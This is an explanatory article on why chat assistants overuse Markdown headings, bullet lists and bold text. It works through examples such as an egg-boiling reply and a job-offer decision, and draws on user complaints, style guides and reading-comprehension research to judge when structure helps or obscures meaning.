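# Overuse of Markdown Headings and Bullet Lists in Conversational AI Replies

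## Markdown in chat replies and what counts as too much of it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which marks such as # and * stand for headings, bullets and bold text. Software then renders the marks as visible layout. This layout suits long instructions, but assistants often use it even when someone has asked a small question, is upset, or is listening to a synthetic voice, which can't show headings. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) describes developers' forums where people remark on bullet points in answers to casual questions and bold headings that nobody requested. Noticing this formatting is easier than agreeing on when it is a fault, because the same list can help one reader and hinder another.

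Markdown began as a convenience for bloggers. Gruber (2004), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, announced it in March 2004 as a tool that converts plain text into HTML, the language of web pages. Dash (2026) recalls in *How Markdown took over the world* that bloggers had often typed HTML by hand to add a link or a bold word, and one mistake could break the design of a whole site. Aaron Swartz, a programmer then aged seventeen, tested the notation before its release. Gruber's main influence was plain-text email, where people already put asterisks around a word to stress it. The project's own page, Daring Fireball's *Markdown*, puts readability above everything else and says a Markdown document should be fit to publish as it stands, without looking full of formatting instructions.

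Markdown then spread beyond blogs. Dash lists Slack, WhatsApp, Discord, Google Docs and Apple Notes among the programs that now accept it, and nearly every project on the code-sharing site GitHub has at least one Markdown file describing its contents. Most of this writing consists of documents, and much of it ended up in the training data for language models.

A chat window has a slightly awkward job with Markdown, because the reply comes in pieces while the model is still generating it. Google's *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) recommends a parser (a program that reads the marks and produces the layout) which can hold text back until its meaning is clear. A piece containing a single asterisk might be the start of a list item, of italics or of bold, and the parser has to wait for the next characters to find out. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg so that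 the yolk stays soft, and the model produces this:

    ### Soft-Boiled Eggs

    **Time:** 6 minutes

    * Start with *boiling* water
    * Cool under the tap

In a window that renders Markdown, the person sees this:

> ### Soft-Boiled Eggs
>
> **Time:** 6 minutes
>
> * Start with *boiling* water
> * Cool under the tap

A friend would have said: "About six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap."

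Some chat windows render only part of Markdown. 37Rb (2024), a user of the forum software Discourse, noticed that its chat window displayed bold text, lists and tables properly but showed a heading's three hash signs instead of formatting it. The user granted that most people would never type a heading into a chat, but added that language models might. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, quoted in the post *FYI* on the company's developer forum, the model by default leaves Markdown out of its final answers when developers build it into their own applications, because some of those applications cannot render it.

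What a model writes depends on its training and its instructions. Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant, partly by using people's ratings of its replies. Many of those ratings are preference data, records of which of two replies a rater liked better. Formatting can affect a rater's choice, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sorts these records by whether the request called for a list, whether the preferred reply was a list, and whether the rejected one was. Instructions come later, in the system prompt, a standing text that a company or developer places before the conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns that the system prompts it publishes apply only to its own chat products (Willison, 2024). Developers who use Claude directly do not get those prompts, so the same model may format its replies differently for them than in Anthropic's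 products.

### Two tests

In one version of the prompt published in *System prompts*, Anthropic told Claude to avoid over-formatting with elements such as bold emphasis and headers, and to use the minimum formatting that makes a reply clear and readable. This is sensible but leaves open how much structure clarity needs. A more usable definition of over-formatting is visible structure that neither the reply's content nor the occasion calls for. The occasion means what the person asked, in what tone, and whether they will read the answer, scan it or hear it.

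The content test consists of three questions. Are the items parallel? Are they steps? Will a reader come back to look one up?

Parallel items are of the same kind and carry about the same weight. Microsoft's style guide asks writers to structure all the items in a list consistently, and eCampusOntario's *Lists*, a textbook chapter, calls bullet points "democratic" because they present every item as equally important. A claim, the reason for it and an exception to it are not parallel, and putting them in three bullets would hide which one depends on which. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tells its writers to use bullets for facts, data and options, but not to explain their reasoning. Google's *List or table?* advises that a single item isn't really a list, so a lone bullet doesn't work either.

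Steps are easier to judge, since numbers show their order and help readers who look away find their place again. The question about looking things up is whether readers will return to the text after the first reading. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, noticed Anthropic moving towards this test. The company had told an earlier Claude to open a separate document window for structured documents "with multiple sections". For Claude 4, it changed the criterion to content that users will "reference, save, or follow", such as meal plans and workout routines. The later wording is better, because plenty of text has several sections that nobody will need to find again.

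If the reader has steps to follow or information to look up, that is a fairly strong reason to structure a reply. Parallel items alone are a weak reason, since "We have apples, pears and plums" contains three and works well as a sentence.

Under the occasion test, formatting depends on whether the person will scan, converse or listen. Microsoft recommends lists because they make complex text easy to scan, and most readers of its documentation do scan, looking for one thing. Someone in conversation reads a short reply once, from start to end, and then answers it. A listener gets no layout, so words such as "first" and "after that" have to convey any order in the material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* offers developers a sample instruction that combines both kinds of consideration. It makes plain paragraphs the default for normal conversation and reserves headings, bold text and lists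 for users who ask for them, answers that compare or rank things, and information that would be harder to scan in a paragraph.

By both tests, the egg reply has too much formatting. Its two bullets are steps of a sort, but there are only two, nobody needs to look either one up, and the person wanted a number. When the tests disagree, someone has to judge which matters more for that reader, unless the person is listening to the reply, which settles the question. Applying the tests to each piece of structure separately also helps, because a reply can contain a useful list under an unnecessary heading. A formatting rate, the number of headings, bullets, numbered items and bold phrases per reply or per 1,000 words, measures how much structure a model produces but cannot by itself show how much of it was too much.

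### Four hard cases

When someone chatting about dinner asks for a carbonara recipe, a short list of ingredients and a set of numbered steps are right, even though the casual tone counts against a list. The person needs to check the ingredients against the fridge and follow the steps in order, and will probably reread the recipe at the stove with one hand busy. The rest of the reply can stay conversational, and it doesn't need a title or a bold "Pro Tips" section at the end. If the person had only wondered aloud what goes into carbonara, one sentence naming the ingredients would be enough.

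A comparison of three phones on four features contains twelve facts, which are hard to follow in prose. Google's *Tables*, a page of guidance for technical writers, recommends a list for single units and a table for items with three or more related pieces of data. Each phone has a name and four values, so the comparison belongs in a table. With a separate bulleted list for each phone, a reader who wants to compare batteries must move between three lists. A table is suitable even in a casual chat, since the person asked for a comparison and will scan it. If the person really wanted to know which phone to buy, the reply should still begin with a sentence that names one. If the person is listening to the reply, the assistant should leave out the table and can give its recommendation with the one or two differences that decide it.

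Lists do the most damage in answers to yes-or-no questions with conditions, in part because the conditions look so parallel. Someone asks whether a shop will take back a jacket. The answer is yes, if the jacket is unworn and was bought less than thirty days ago, or at any time if it is faulty. As bullets, the conditions become "Unworn", "Bought within 30 days" and "Faulty", and a reader could easily think the jacket must meet all three. The bullets leave out connectives, words such as "and", "or", "because" and "unless" that show how two statements are related. Microsoft's guide tells writers to leave "and" and "or" off the ends of list items, which works for a menu of options but not for these conditions. An introductory line can't repair the list, since neither "all of these" nor "any of these" is true. The full sentence is longer than the three bullets but gives the conditions correctly.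 A shop assistant who checks returns all day might reasonably want a list, with the two ways of qualifying set apart.

The bereaved person who asks for a checklist of funeral tasks is the hardest of the four cases. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, reproduces Anthropic's formatting rules for one of its recent models from a public collection of leaked prompts. Under these rules, Claude should use lists when people ask for them, but no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats. The stated reason is that formatting lends a formal and professional tone that may feel at odds with the conversation. Both rules apply to this person, but they conflict, and the passage doesn't rank them.

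The reply should probably include the checklist the person asked for. There are many funeral tasks, some have to come before others, and the person will be ticking them off over several days on little sleep, perhaps sharing them with a brother or sister. Leaving out the list for the sake of tone would make a grieving reader pick the tasks out of paragraphs. Anthropic's concern about tone still applies to the rest of the reply, so the words of sympathy belong in ordinary sentences, without a heading or bold type. The right format is much less clear when someone writes only that their father has died and that they don't know what to do, because they have not asked for a checklist and may not be asking about tasks at all.

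### Faults that resemble over-formatting

Excessive length is a separate fault from over-formatting, and a reply can be too long without using any Markdown. A well-formatted funeral checklist could still run to forty items when the person needed ten. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia could get four plain paragraphs on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne before the word "Canberra". The egg reply's only fault is over-formatting. At thirteen words, it is one word longer than the friend's answer, and it renders correctly and breaks no instruction.

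Markdown that fails to render is easy to mistake for over-formatting because the raw symbols clutter the screen. In *Unrendered Markdown in the Ask ChatGPT Reply feature*, a report on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes selecting part of a ChatGPT reply to ask about it. The reply had displayed correctly, but the preview of the selection above the typing box showed raw asterisks, hash marks and table pipes. The text was the same in both places, so the fault lay in the software and would have affected a necessary table as much as an unnecessary one.

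Sometimes the model's Markdown is itself faulty. Programmers set code apart with a fence, a line of three backticks above and below it. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) describe a user who asks for a Markdown tutorial with two code examples. The model fences both the whole tutorial and the examples inside it. An inner fence then closes the outer one early, and the remaining text appears outside the code block, although the content is right and the structure appropriate. Across nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Lee and Kang found correct content with broken fences in 38.0% of the valid replies to their main set of prompts. That figure comes from a stress test and does not describe everyday chat. The prompts asked for documents containing code, a third of them included an instruction to fence the entire reply, and some of the breakages would go unnoticed in a chat window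 that tolerates such errors.

A reply can disobey a format instruction without being over-formatted, and may even have too little structure, as when a person asks for a table of three phones and gets a short, clear paragraph. Obedience is also a poor guide to a model's habits, because an instruction to avoid bullets only forces a model to change if it would otherwise have used them (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ReFormBench*). Gao and colleagues therefore collected each model's replies to the same questions without format instructions, and separately measured how well it followed instructions that went against its usual format. This measure ranked models differently from compliance alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met all three requirements of an instruction slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B, at 66.39% against 65.46%, but Qwen did better at departing from its own unprompted format, at 47.84% against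 44.81%.

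## Short answers and casual chat

Someone who asks a small question rarely says how the answer should look, so the layout depends on the model's own habits. *ChatGPT's Over-Formatted Responses Are Pushing Users Away*, an article on a site about AI tools, describes what people can expect if they ask ChatGPT what daylight saving time is: a condescending first line, a header with a sun emoji, three bullets and a section called "Key Takeaway". The article offers this as a likely reply and not as a transcript, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The pattern is easy to write out and count, though:

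> ### Understanding Daylight Saving Time
>
> * **What it is:** Clocks go forward one hour in spring
> * **Why it exists:** Evenings stay light for longer
> * **When it ends:** Clocks go back one hour in autumn
>
> **Key takeaway:** Daylight saving time gives people an extra hour of evening light.

One sentence would be enough: "It's when clocks go forward an hour in spring so that evenings stay light for longer."

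The formatted reply has 45 words, and the plain sentence has 16. In the formatted reply, twelve words answer the question, seven after "What it is" and five after "Why it exists". Another seven, about autumn, add a fact the person didn't ask for. The other 26 are part of the layout: four in the heading, nine in the bullet labels, two in "Key takeaway", and eleven in a closing sentence that mostly repeats the second bullet.

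These numbers involve some judgement. "Why it exists" serves the same purpose as "so that", and a definition of daylight saving time could reasonably mention that the clocks go back. If we count both as part of the answer, the reply has 22 words of answer and 23 of layout. On either count, at least half of the reply is layout, and the reader reads seven words before the first one about clocks.

The formatted reply is 29 words longer than the plain one, which adds about seven seconds of reading time at 240 words a minute. Few people would complain about that, so the objection must have a reason other than lost time.

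### Conversational norms

A heavily formatted reply to a casual message may break the ordinary rules of conversation. In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation assume the other person is cooperating, and he set out some of these rules as maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

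The bullet about autumn breaks Grice's maxim of quantity, because it adds information the exchange didn't need. The heading, the labels and the takeaway break his maxim of manner, because they add words with almost no information. But manner also includes being orderly, and a numbered recipe is very orderly, so the maxims count against this reply but not against lists in general.

A broken maxim matters mainly because of what the hearer concludes from it. Grice imagined a reviewer who wrote that a singer produced a series of sounds resembling the score of a song, instead of writing that she sang it. Readers assume that the reviewer had a reason for the roundabout description and conclude that the singing was bad. Someone who asks a casual question and gets an answer with a title and labels might likewise look for a reason, and decide that the question was harder than it seemed or that the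 assistant thinks they are a slow learner.

Grice had doubts about the rule against giving too much information. He thought that breaking it might only waste time, although he added that hearers could look for a point in the excess. Regular users of chat assistants have probably stopped looking for one, because they have seen so many headings on small answers that they can't judge the size of a question from a heading. As a result, headings no longer insult them or help them spot an important answer.

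In a 1974 paper based on recordings of ordinary talk, the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson explained how people manage to speak one at a time with few gaps and overlaps. A turn is made of units, which can be sentences, clauses or single words, and listeners can usually tell when a unit is about to end. At that point the speaker may choose who talks next, for instance by asking that person something. If the speaker doesn't choose, anyone else may start, and if nobody starts, the speaker may carry on. A speaker therefore gets one unit at a time and has to do something extra, such as announcing a story, to keep others from starting.

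During a long reply, the person can't respond until the end unless they press a stop button. This is as true of four plain paragraphs as of a heading and bullets, though a heading also signals that more is coming, a little like "you'll never guess what happened" in conversation. So far, this is an argument against length. It counts against formatting in particular only if a list also looks finished, as a document does, and so discourages the person from replying.

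The premise that a list signals the end of a conversation is the weakest part of the argument. Questionnaires are lists, and people answer them. On OpenAI's developer forum, Sam asked the company for fewer bullets in a thread titled *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*. A later post in the thread asks another user who had complained three numbered questions, which clearly invite a reply.

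### An early test with transcripts

*Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts* (Koyuturk, Yavari and colleagues, 2023) reproduces conversations that bear on this premise. The study is dated, since it used the 23 March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted ChatGPT to teach social media literacy through conversation, and at this stage they did all the testing themselves.

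One tester asked ChatGPT to act as a friend and talk about the downsides of social media. ChatGPT agreed, then produced seven numbered items, from addiction to the loss of face-to-face contact, each with a label and a short explanation. It ended with a paragraph of general advice and asked no questions. When a tester requested questions and no bullet points, ChatGPT wrote seven numbered items that each opened with a question. One tester, a novice, said they had expected a natural conversation because the product was a chatbot.

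The transcripts vary in both layout and questions, so it is possible to compare what the testers typed next.

| ChatGPT's reply | How it ended | What the tester typed next |
|---|---|---|
| Six numbered items | No question | "it sounds awful" |
| Plain paragraph | No question | "I see" |
| One numbered item | Personal question | 23 words about checking notifications |
| Plain paragraphs | Personal question | 26 words about friends who take social media seriously |
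| Plain paragraphs | Quiz question | "by doing fact checking" |
| Five numbered items | Question about future precautions | "yes I will" |

The testers' messages depended on what ChatGPT had asked and hardly at all on how it had laid out the reply. Without a question, they typed two or three words after a list and after plain text alike. A personal question drew a full answer in both formats, and a quiz question after plain paragraphs got only four words. The five-item list might seem to support the premise, but its question was one that "yes" could answer. (ChatGPT had also asked "Why or why not?", and the tester ignored it.)

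A handful of conversations can't settle whether lists discourage replies, especially since the testers were Koyuturk and colleagues themselves, who had a reason to keep typing that a real user might not have. The conversation with the "friend" stops after ChatGPT's seven items, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary person would have answered. Still, the transcripts make it unlikely that lists alone discourage replies. The short answers are better explained by the model not asking a question, which can happen in any format.

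The prompts that worked best told ChatGPT to explain one aspect, ask one short question, wait for the answer, and then comment on it. This resembles the turn-taking that Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson described, in which a speaker makes a small contribution and then clearly hands over the turn. But after slight changes to the wording, ChatGPT sometimes asked a question, promised to wait, supplied the student's answer itself, and then praised it. Those replies had no bullets, but they broke turn-taking more seriously than a list would.

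### Complaints from users and developers

Sam's complaint is about documents more than conversation. ChatGPT put bullets into letters, messages and narrative texts, sometimes after Sam had asked for paragraphs, and Sam had to request a new version or remove the bullets by hand. Another user asked "the new 5.2 ChatGPT" for an email and got bullets, which suggests the post was written soon after OpenAI released the model in December 2025. A third user wanted help with brainstorming and got more than ten bullets at a time. This person didn't mind bullets as such, but found that ChatGPT tried to cover every angle, which is partly a complaint about length.

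The complaints about bold text are older. In *Excessive used of "bold" formatting*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users identify the model as GPT-4o, the standard ChatGPT model from May 2024 to August 2025. The first poster reported that bold could take up almost half of an answer and made the text harder to read. One user asked for a correction eight times, then started a new conversation and asked four more times before getting a readable result. Another reported the problem in the app but not on the website, while others saw it in both.

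*Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly* does concern ordinary chat. The user had left standing instructions for a conversational tone, with no bold text or numbered lists, but kept getting numbered lists with bold headings. According to the post, this had started only that week, and GPT-4o had been "perfect" before. The sudden start suggests that OpenAI had changed something, so the thread may describe a temporary problem rather than a lasting habit. In *Ask HN*, an August 2025 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone asked more generally whether ChatGPT needed to make so many lists.

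Developers have the same trouble with bots they build for other people. In *Bullet Points Formatted Answers*, a thread in the Botpress chatbot platform's support community, one developer describes a bot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. When someone suggested that the bot was copying lists from those documents, the developer replied that they contained no bullets and that the bot's instructions said "never" to use any. The bot often used them anyway, sometimes giving its whole answer as a single bullet, which the developer called "odd and jarring". A second AI step could have removed the bullets, but it would have made a slow bot slower. Users can't change the bot's instructions, so the developer has to solve the problem for them.

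By the second half of 2026, most complaints with a known date are about prose. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collects a week of Reddit posts from August, in which heavy users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT describe one-line answers buried under paragraphs of jargon. The site documents the downsides of AI, so it has a reason to pick the angriest posts. *Two habits of ChatGPT 5.5 that significantly worsen the experience*, a post on OpenAI's forum, criticizes replies that miss the main point and hedge constantly. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as concise and direct by default, and tells developers that conversational products may still need explicit guidance on formatting.

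On 7 September 2026, Breunig called Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He attributed this partly to a system prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. If he is right about the prose, removing the bullets can leave readers with the same disconnected statements, without the white space that separated them.

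Complaints may have shifted from bullets to prose because newer models format less, or because people now find something else more annoying. Forum threads can't show which explanation is right, because their participants are self-selected. Someone who likes bullets, or has never noticed them, has little reason to start a thread, and a title about excessive bullets attracts others who dislike them. A couple of dozen posts about a product with hundreds of millions of users show that the problem exists and which tasks it spoils, but not how common it is.

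A figure for chatbot users in general would be better, and there is now one for irritation. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot. But people swear at software for many reasons, so that figure doesn't measure annoyance with formatting. A more useful number would be the share of conversations in which someone asks for the same answer again without the bullets. AI companies could count these requests in their logs. The count would miss people who put up with the layout and say nothing, so a survey would have to reach them.

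### Formatting as a sign of machine writing

Formatting can cause social problems when a person sends an AI reply to someone else, for example as a letter, because many readers now take bold labels and tidy bullets as evidence that the sender didn't write the text. This problem doesn't arise inside the chat window, where the person already knows that a machine wrote the reply.

Volunteer editors maintain a Wikipedia advice page on signs of AI writing to help others spot undisclosed machine-written text. The signs include mechanical use of bold, headings with every main word capitalised, small tables that would read better as prose, and lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon. The daylight saving reply has all of these except the table in just five lines. In one of the page's examples, from an October 2024 discussion about deleting an article, a participant answers objections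 to the article under report-style labels such as "Conflict of Interest" and "Notability". Other editors in such a discussion want to know what a person thinks, and the labels give them reason to doubt that the answers are the participant's own thinking.

As of October 2026, the page includes Markdown among the most common signs of recent machine-written text on Wikipedia, partly because Wikipedia has its own notation for headings and bold, so pasted Markdown shows up as raw symbols. Suspected AI use can have consequences because English Wikipedia has prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content since March 2026, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation.

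Moderators elsewhere have borrowed the list. In *Signs of AI writing*, a post on a forum for artists who use the painting program Krita, a moderator recalls a wave of spam with emoji bullets, a lot of bold text and capitalised headings. The moderator suspected that most members didn't know the forum allowed headings. A heading is therefore fairly strong evidence of AI writing on that forum, though it wouldn't be in a technical manual.

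The signs can also mislead. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing warns editors that people also write this way, because the models learned from human writing, and that most of the signs are not enough by themselves to justify quick deletion. It also cites a 2025 study of German theses, in which readers recognised 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones. The study tested judgements of whole texts, not formatting, but it gives some idea of the risk that people who have always written in labelled bullets will now lose readers' trust. Some newer models have instructions to avoid excessive bold, so their text may pass as human more easily than these people's lists.

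## What lists and headings do to a reader's understanding

The conditions for returning a jacket became misleading when they were turned into a list because the bullets left out "if" and "or". The same could happen to any reply that contains reasoning, such as advice on choosing a loan or changing jobs. Psychologists studied how readers cope with missing connections between statements long before chatbots existed, but most of their evidence comes from textbooks and websites.

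The argument against lists is that they tend to obscure how the statements in a piece of reasoning support, limit or depend on one another. Prose usually marks these relations with words like "because" and "unless". Bullets tend to drop those words and present every item as an equal, so readers have to work out the relations themselves, and some get them wrong or don't notice that anything is missing.

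Reasoning depends on how facts relate to each other. "She resigned because they offered her money" and "She resigned although they offered her money" contain the same two facts but describe very different people. The effect of leaving out the connective is harder to judge. Kintsch and Rawson explain in a handbook chapter on comprehension that writers often, but not always, signal relations in the wording, and that readers often have to make inferences to connect a passage. Anyone who reads "Ana dropped the glass. Her brother fetched a broom" knows without effort why he fetched it. A missing connective does harm when the reader lacks the knowledge to supply it, or when more than one would fit, as in the resignation example.

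The claim that bullets drop connectives such as "although" is plausible but needs testing. Style guides ask for list items that match in form, and short noun phrases are the easiest to match. "Higher train fares" works as a bullet, whereas "although the fares would be higher" looks like half a sentence. Researchers could test the claim by having a model answer the same questions with and without bullets, then counting the connectives in each set of answers.

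### A job offer in three versions

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job they like for a better-paid one in another city. A reply in prose might be:

> The new job pays £5,000 more, but most of that would go on train fares. The journey also takes ninety minutes each way, so you'd be worn out if you went in every day. They do let people work from home three days a week, although only after a six-month trial. I'd take the job if they'll waive the trial. Otherwise I'd stay put, because you like your team and you aren't short of money.

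Here is the same advice as a typical list:

> * £5,000 more pay
> * Higher train fares
> * Ninety-minute journey each way
> * Home working three days a week after a six-month trial
> * Good team and no money worries where you are now
> * Ask them to waive the trial

Every bullet is accurate, and most of the facts are there. The relations between them have mostly gone.

| Words lost | Relation | What a reader of the bullets could conclude |
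|---|---|---|
| "but most of that" | Concession | The fares are a small cost beside the £5,000 |
| "so you'd be worn out if" | Consequence, with a condition | The journey is just as bad for someone who goes in twice a week |
| "although only" | Concession | Home working is simply a benefit of the job |
| "I'd take the job if" | Condition | They should ask about the trial and take the job whatever the answer |
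| "Otherwise" | Alternative | The reply never recommends turning the job down |
| "because" | Reason | The good team counts against the job even if the company waives the trial |

These losses aren't equally serious. The word "after" is still in the bullet about home working, so the reader learns about the six-month wait and can probably see that it's a drawback. Losing "if" and "otherwise" is much worse. Someone could follow the list's only instruction by asking the company to waive the trial, then accept the job even after being refused, which is the opposite of what the prose advised.

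The list has the advantage of being shorter, at 36 words to the prose's 75. Someone who had already talked the decision through with a friend might like it as a reminder of what to weigh.

A third version keeps both the bullets and the connectives:

> * The new job pays £5,000 more, but most of that would go on train fares.
> * The journey also takes ninety minutes each way, so you'd be worn out if you went in every day.
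> * They do let people work from home three days a week, although only after a six-month trial.
> * I'd take the job if they'll waive the trial.
> * Otherwise I'd stay put, because you like your team and you aren't short of money.

No relation is missing now, which suggests that most of the harm came from the wording. A paragraph that omits the relations also suggests this. "The job pays £5,000 more. Train fares are higher. The journey takes ninety minutes each way" leaves the reader with the same puzzle as the list of fragments. Breunig complains about this kind of prose in newer Claude models, describing it as bulleted lists without the bullets.

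The bullets in the third version still cause small problems of their own. The recommendation is fourth of five items that look equally important, although the other four support or limit it. "Otherwise" in the last item depends on the bullet above, so a reader who looks there first has to go back. Moving the recommendation to the top would fix most of this. The stronger objection to the layout is that a writer who has decided on bullets is more likely to write fragments.

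### Readers who can fill the gaps

The best-known experiments on missing links between ideas in a text appear in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, a 1996 paper by Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch. In one experiment, junior high school students each read one of three versions of a biology text and learned more from the versions with better connections and more explanation.

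The other experiment used four versions of a text on heart disease and varied two kinds of coherence separately. Local coherence is how easily a reader can connect one sentence to the next. The researchers raised it by replacing pronouns with nouns, repeating key terms and adding connectives. Global coherence is how clearly each part of a text relates to its overall subject. They raised it by adding headings and sentences that tied paragraphs to the topic. One version had both sets of changes, one had neither, and the other two had one set each. After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered, answered questions and sorted key words into groups.

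These tasks measure different depths of understanding. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) explains the distinction that McNamara's team relied on. A reader's "textbase" is a network of the ideas a text states. A "situation model" combines those ideas with what the reader already knew. A reader can remember that a heart valve closes after each beat with only a textbase, but needs a situation model to work out what happens when a valve leaks.

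All the students recalled more from the coherent text, according to Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), a summary for editors. In tasks that needed a situation model, students who knew little about the subject again did better with the coherent version, but students who knew a lot did better with the version that had gaps. McNamara's team argued that the gaps made knowledgeable students use what they knew, and that this effort improved their understanding, while the other students lacked the knowledge to fill them.

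Editing Research concludes that writers of educational texts might use fewer words such as "therefore", so that students make the connections themselves. This would be a reasonable defence of lists that leave out connectives, at least for readers who know the subject, but the evidence is mixed. Long and colleagues point out that across this paper and a companion study, gaps sometimes helped knowledgeable readers and sometimes made no difference on measures of deeper understanding.

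Their own experiment also suggests that coherence involves much more than connectives. They gave 108 students plots from *Star Trek* in a more or a less coherent version. The less coherent version might call one character Geordi, LaForge and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these were the same man. Knowledge and coherence again interacted, this time in whether students felt they vividly remembered a sentence.

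Someone who asks a chat assistant how heart valves work is probably closer to the students who knew little, and needs the connectives. In the job offer example, the reader knows far more than the assistant about their team, their savings and how they feel about trains. Such background knowledge helps people infer how the world works, but it is much less use for guessing how the assistant weighed six bullets, so it won't tell the reader that the advice depended on the trial.

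The 1996 experiments by McNamara's team support the claim that readers without enough knowledge struggle to fill gaps in a text. The experiments compared versions of continuous text, so they don't show that bullets create those gaps. Headings were part of what made the better text coherent, so the experiments don't count against headings either. But the team changed headings and linking sentences together, so the results can't show how much the headings contributed.

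Ted Sanders and Leo Noordman (2000) came closer to testing the difference between an argument and a list in *The Role of Coherence Relations and Their Linguistic Markers in Text Processing*. They put the same sentence into different texts, where it either solved a problem or added another item to a series. People read the sentence faster and recalled it better when it solved a problem. Explicit markers of the relation also sped up reading but did not improve recall. Readers evidently worked out the relation without the marker, so removing a "because" does not always remove the reason. They may be more likely to fail with the job offer, where several relations are possible and the context doesn't settle which one is right.

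### Bulleted plans and slides

The most quoted attacks on bullet points come from business and engineering, and they rely on individual cases. *Strategic Stories*, a 1998 Harvard Business Review article by Shaw, Brown and Bromiley, criticised the bulleted plans that managers wrote at 3M and elsewhere. One example is a five-year plan with three goals: to raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30% and introduce ten new products a year.

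These goals could fit together in several ways. A bigger market share might produce the profits that pay for new products. New products might increase both market share and profits. Or the company might expect high profits anyway and spend them on advertising and development to gain market share. Each strategy has a different first step, and managers could all approve the list while each had a different strategy in mind.

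*Strategic Stories* argues that "bullets leave critical relationships unspecified." Shaw and his co-authors thought a list could express only sequence, priority or membership of a group. That is true of a list of fragments, but bullets written as full sentences can express anything a sentence can. They also suspected that bullets let managers believe they had made a plan when they had only listed some good things to do. This may be the more important point for chat replies, because a model can produce six sensible bullets about a job offer without any conclusion about whether to take it.

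The article also appeals to memory research showing that people tend to remember the first and last items on a list and forget the middle. This result is well established, but it comes mostly from experiments in which people memorise a series of unrelated words. Reading a four-bullet reply that stays on the screen is a much easier task. Shaw and colleagues wanted managers to write plans as stories, with a starting situation, an obstacle and a way past it. They described how this worked at 3M but did not run an experiment comparing stories with bullets.

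Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of information, argued against slides in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003). His most serious example concerns the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of foam struck its wing during launch in January 2003, and while the crew were in orbit, Boeing engineers presented slides to NASA about the possible damage. According to the title of one slide Tufte analysed, the test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested that the real danger was lower than calculated. The slide had several levels of bullets, and the foam's volume appeared at the bottom. It was about 1,920 cubic inches, while the pieces used in the tests were about 3. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

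In prose, the engineers would have had to connect these two points. A sentence such as "The tests look reassuring, although they used pieces 640 times smaller than this one" makes it obvious that the tests were of little use. The slide put the size of the foam several levels below the title, so a busy manager could read both and not see that one undermined the other. The board that investigated the accident quoted Tufte's analysis and criticised NASA's use of slides in place of technical papers.

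This case is vivid but weak evidence about bullets in general. Tufte chose the slide knowing how the flight ended. Its title would have been misleading in any layout, and the same engineers might have written an equally misleading memo. Nobody can know whether NASA's managers would have acted differently on a better document.

An experiment by Joanna Garner and Michael Alley (2013) gives a little support to Tufte's side. Engineering students who saw slides with a full-sentence headline and a picture understood the material better than students who saw a short heading above bullets. The headlines are relevant here because a sentence can express a relation that a two-word heading can't. However, the group with sentence headlines also had better pictures, so it's unclear which helped.

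### The case for headings and scanning

Headings have much better experimental support than critics of slides might suggest. In 1989, the psychologist Robert Lorch reviewed research on headings, overviews, summaries and other devices that point out a text's content or organisation. Almost all of them improved memory for the information they pointed to, but they often had no effect on memory for the rest.

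Jukka Hyönä and Lorch (2004) tracked people's eyes as they read long texts on several topics, with and without headings. People needed less time on the sentence introducing each topic when the text had headings, presumably because they already knew what was coming. Lorch, Elizabeth Lorch and Inman (1993) found that readers of a text with headings, overviews and summaries remembered more of its topics and recalled them in a more organised way. Headings therefore help people find topics again and remember that they were covered, but add little to what people learn about each one.

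The selective effect also explains a weakness of bold labels. In a reply about the job, an assistant might put "Pay", "Commute" and "Flexibility" in bold. If labels improve memory mainly for what they point to, the reader will remember that the decision involved pay, commuting and flexibility, which they might well have known already. The useful information was the condition introduced by "if", which assistants don't usually put in bold.

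Advice on web writing draws on research into headings and scanning. For instance, *How people read*, from Readability Guidelines, lists a 1985 paper by Lorch and Lorch on topic structure and recall, and a study of web pages by John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen. In *How Users Read on the Web*, Nielsen (1997) reported that 79% of test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word. He recommended highlighted keywords, informative subheadings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph.

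Morkes and Nielsen tested this advice with 51 people and five versions of a website about tourism in Nebraska. The control version used the promotional style common on websites at the time, and one passage listed the state's most popular attractions and their visitor numbers in a long sentence. The other versions changed the length, the layout, the tone, or all three. The researchers measured how long people took to find information, how many mistakes they made, what they remembered and how much they liked the site, then combined these into a single usability score.

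| Version | Gain in usability over the promotional text |
|---|---|
| About half as many words | 58% |
| Layout that is easy to scan | 47% |
| Neutral tone | 27% |
| All three changes | 124% |

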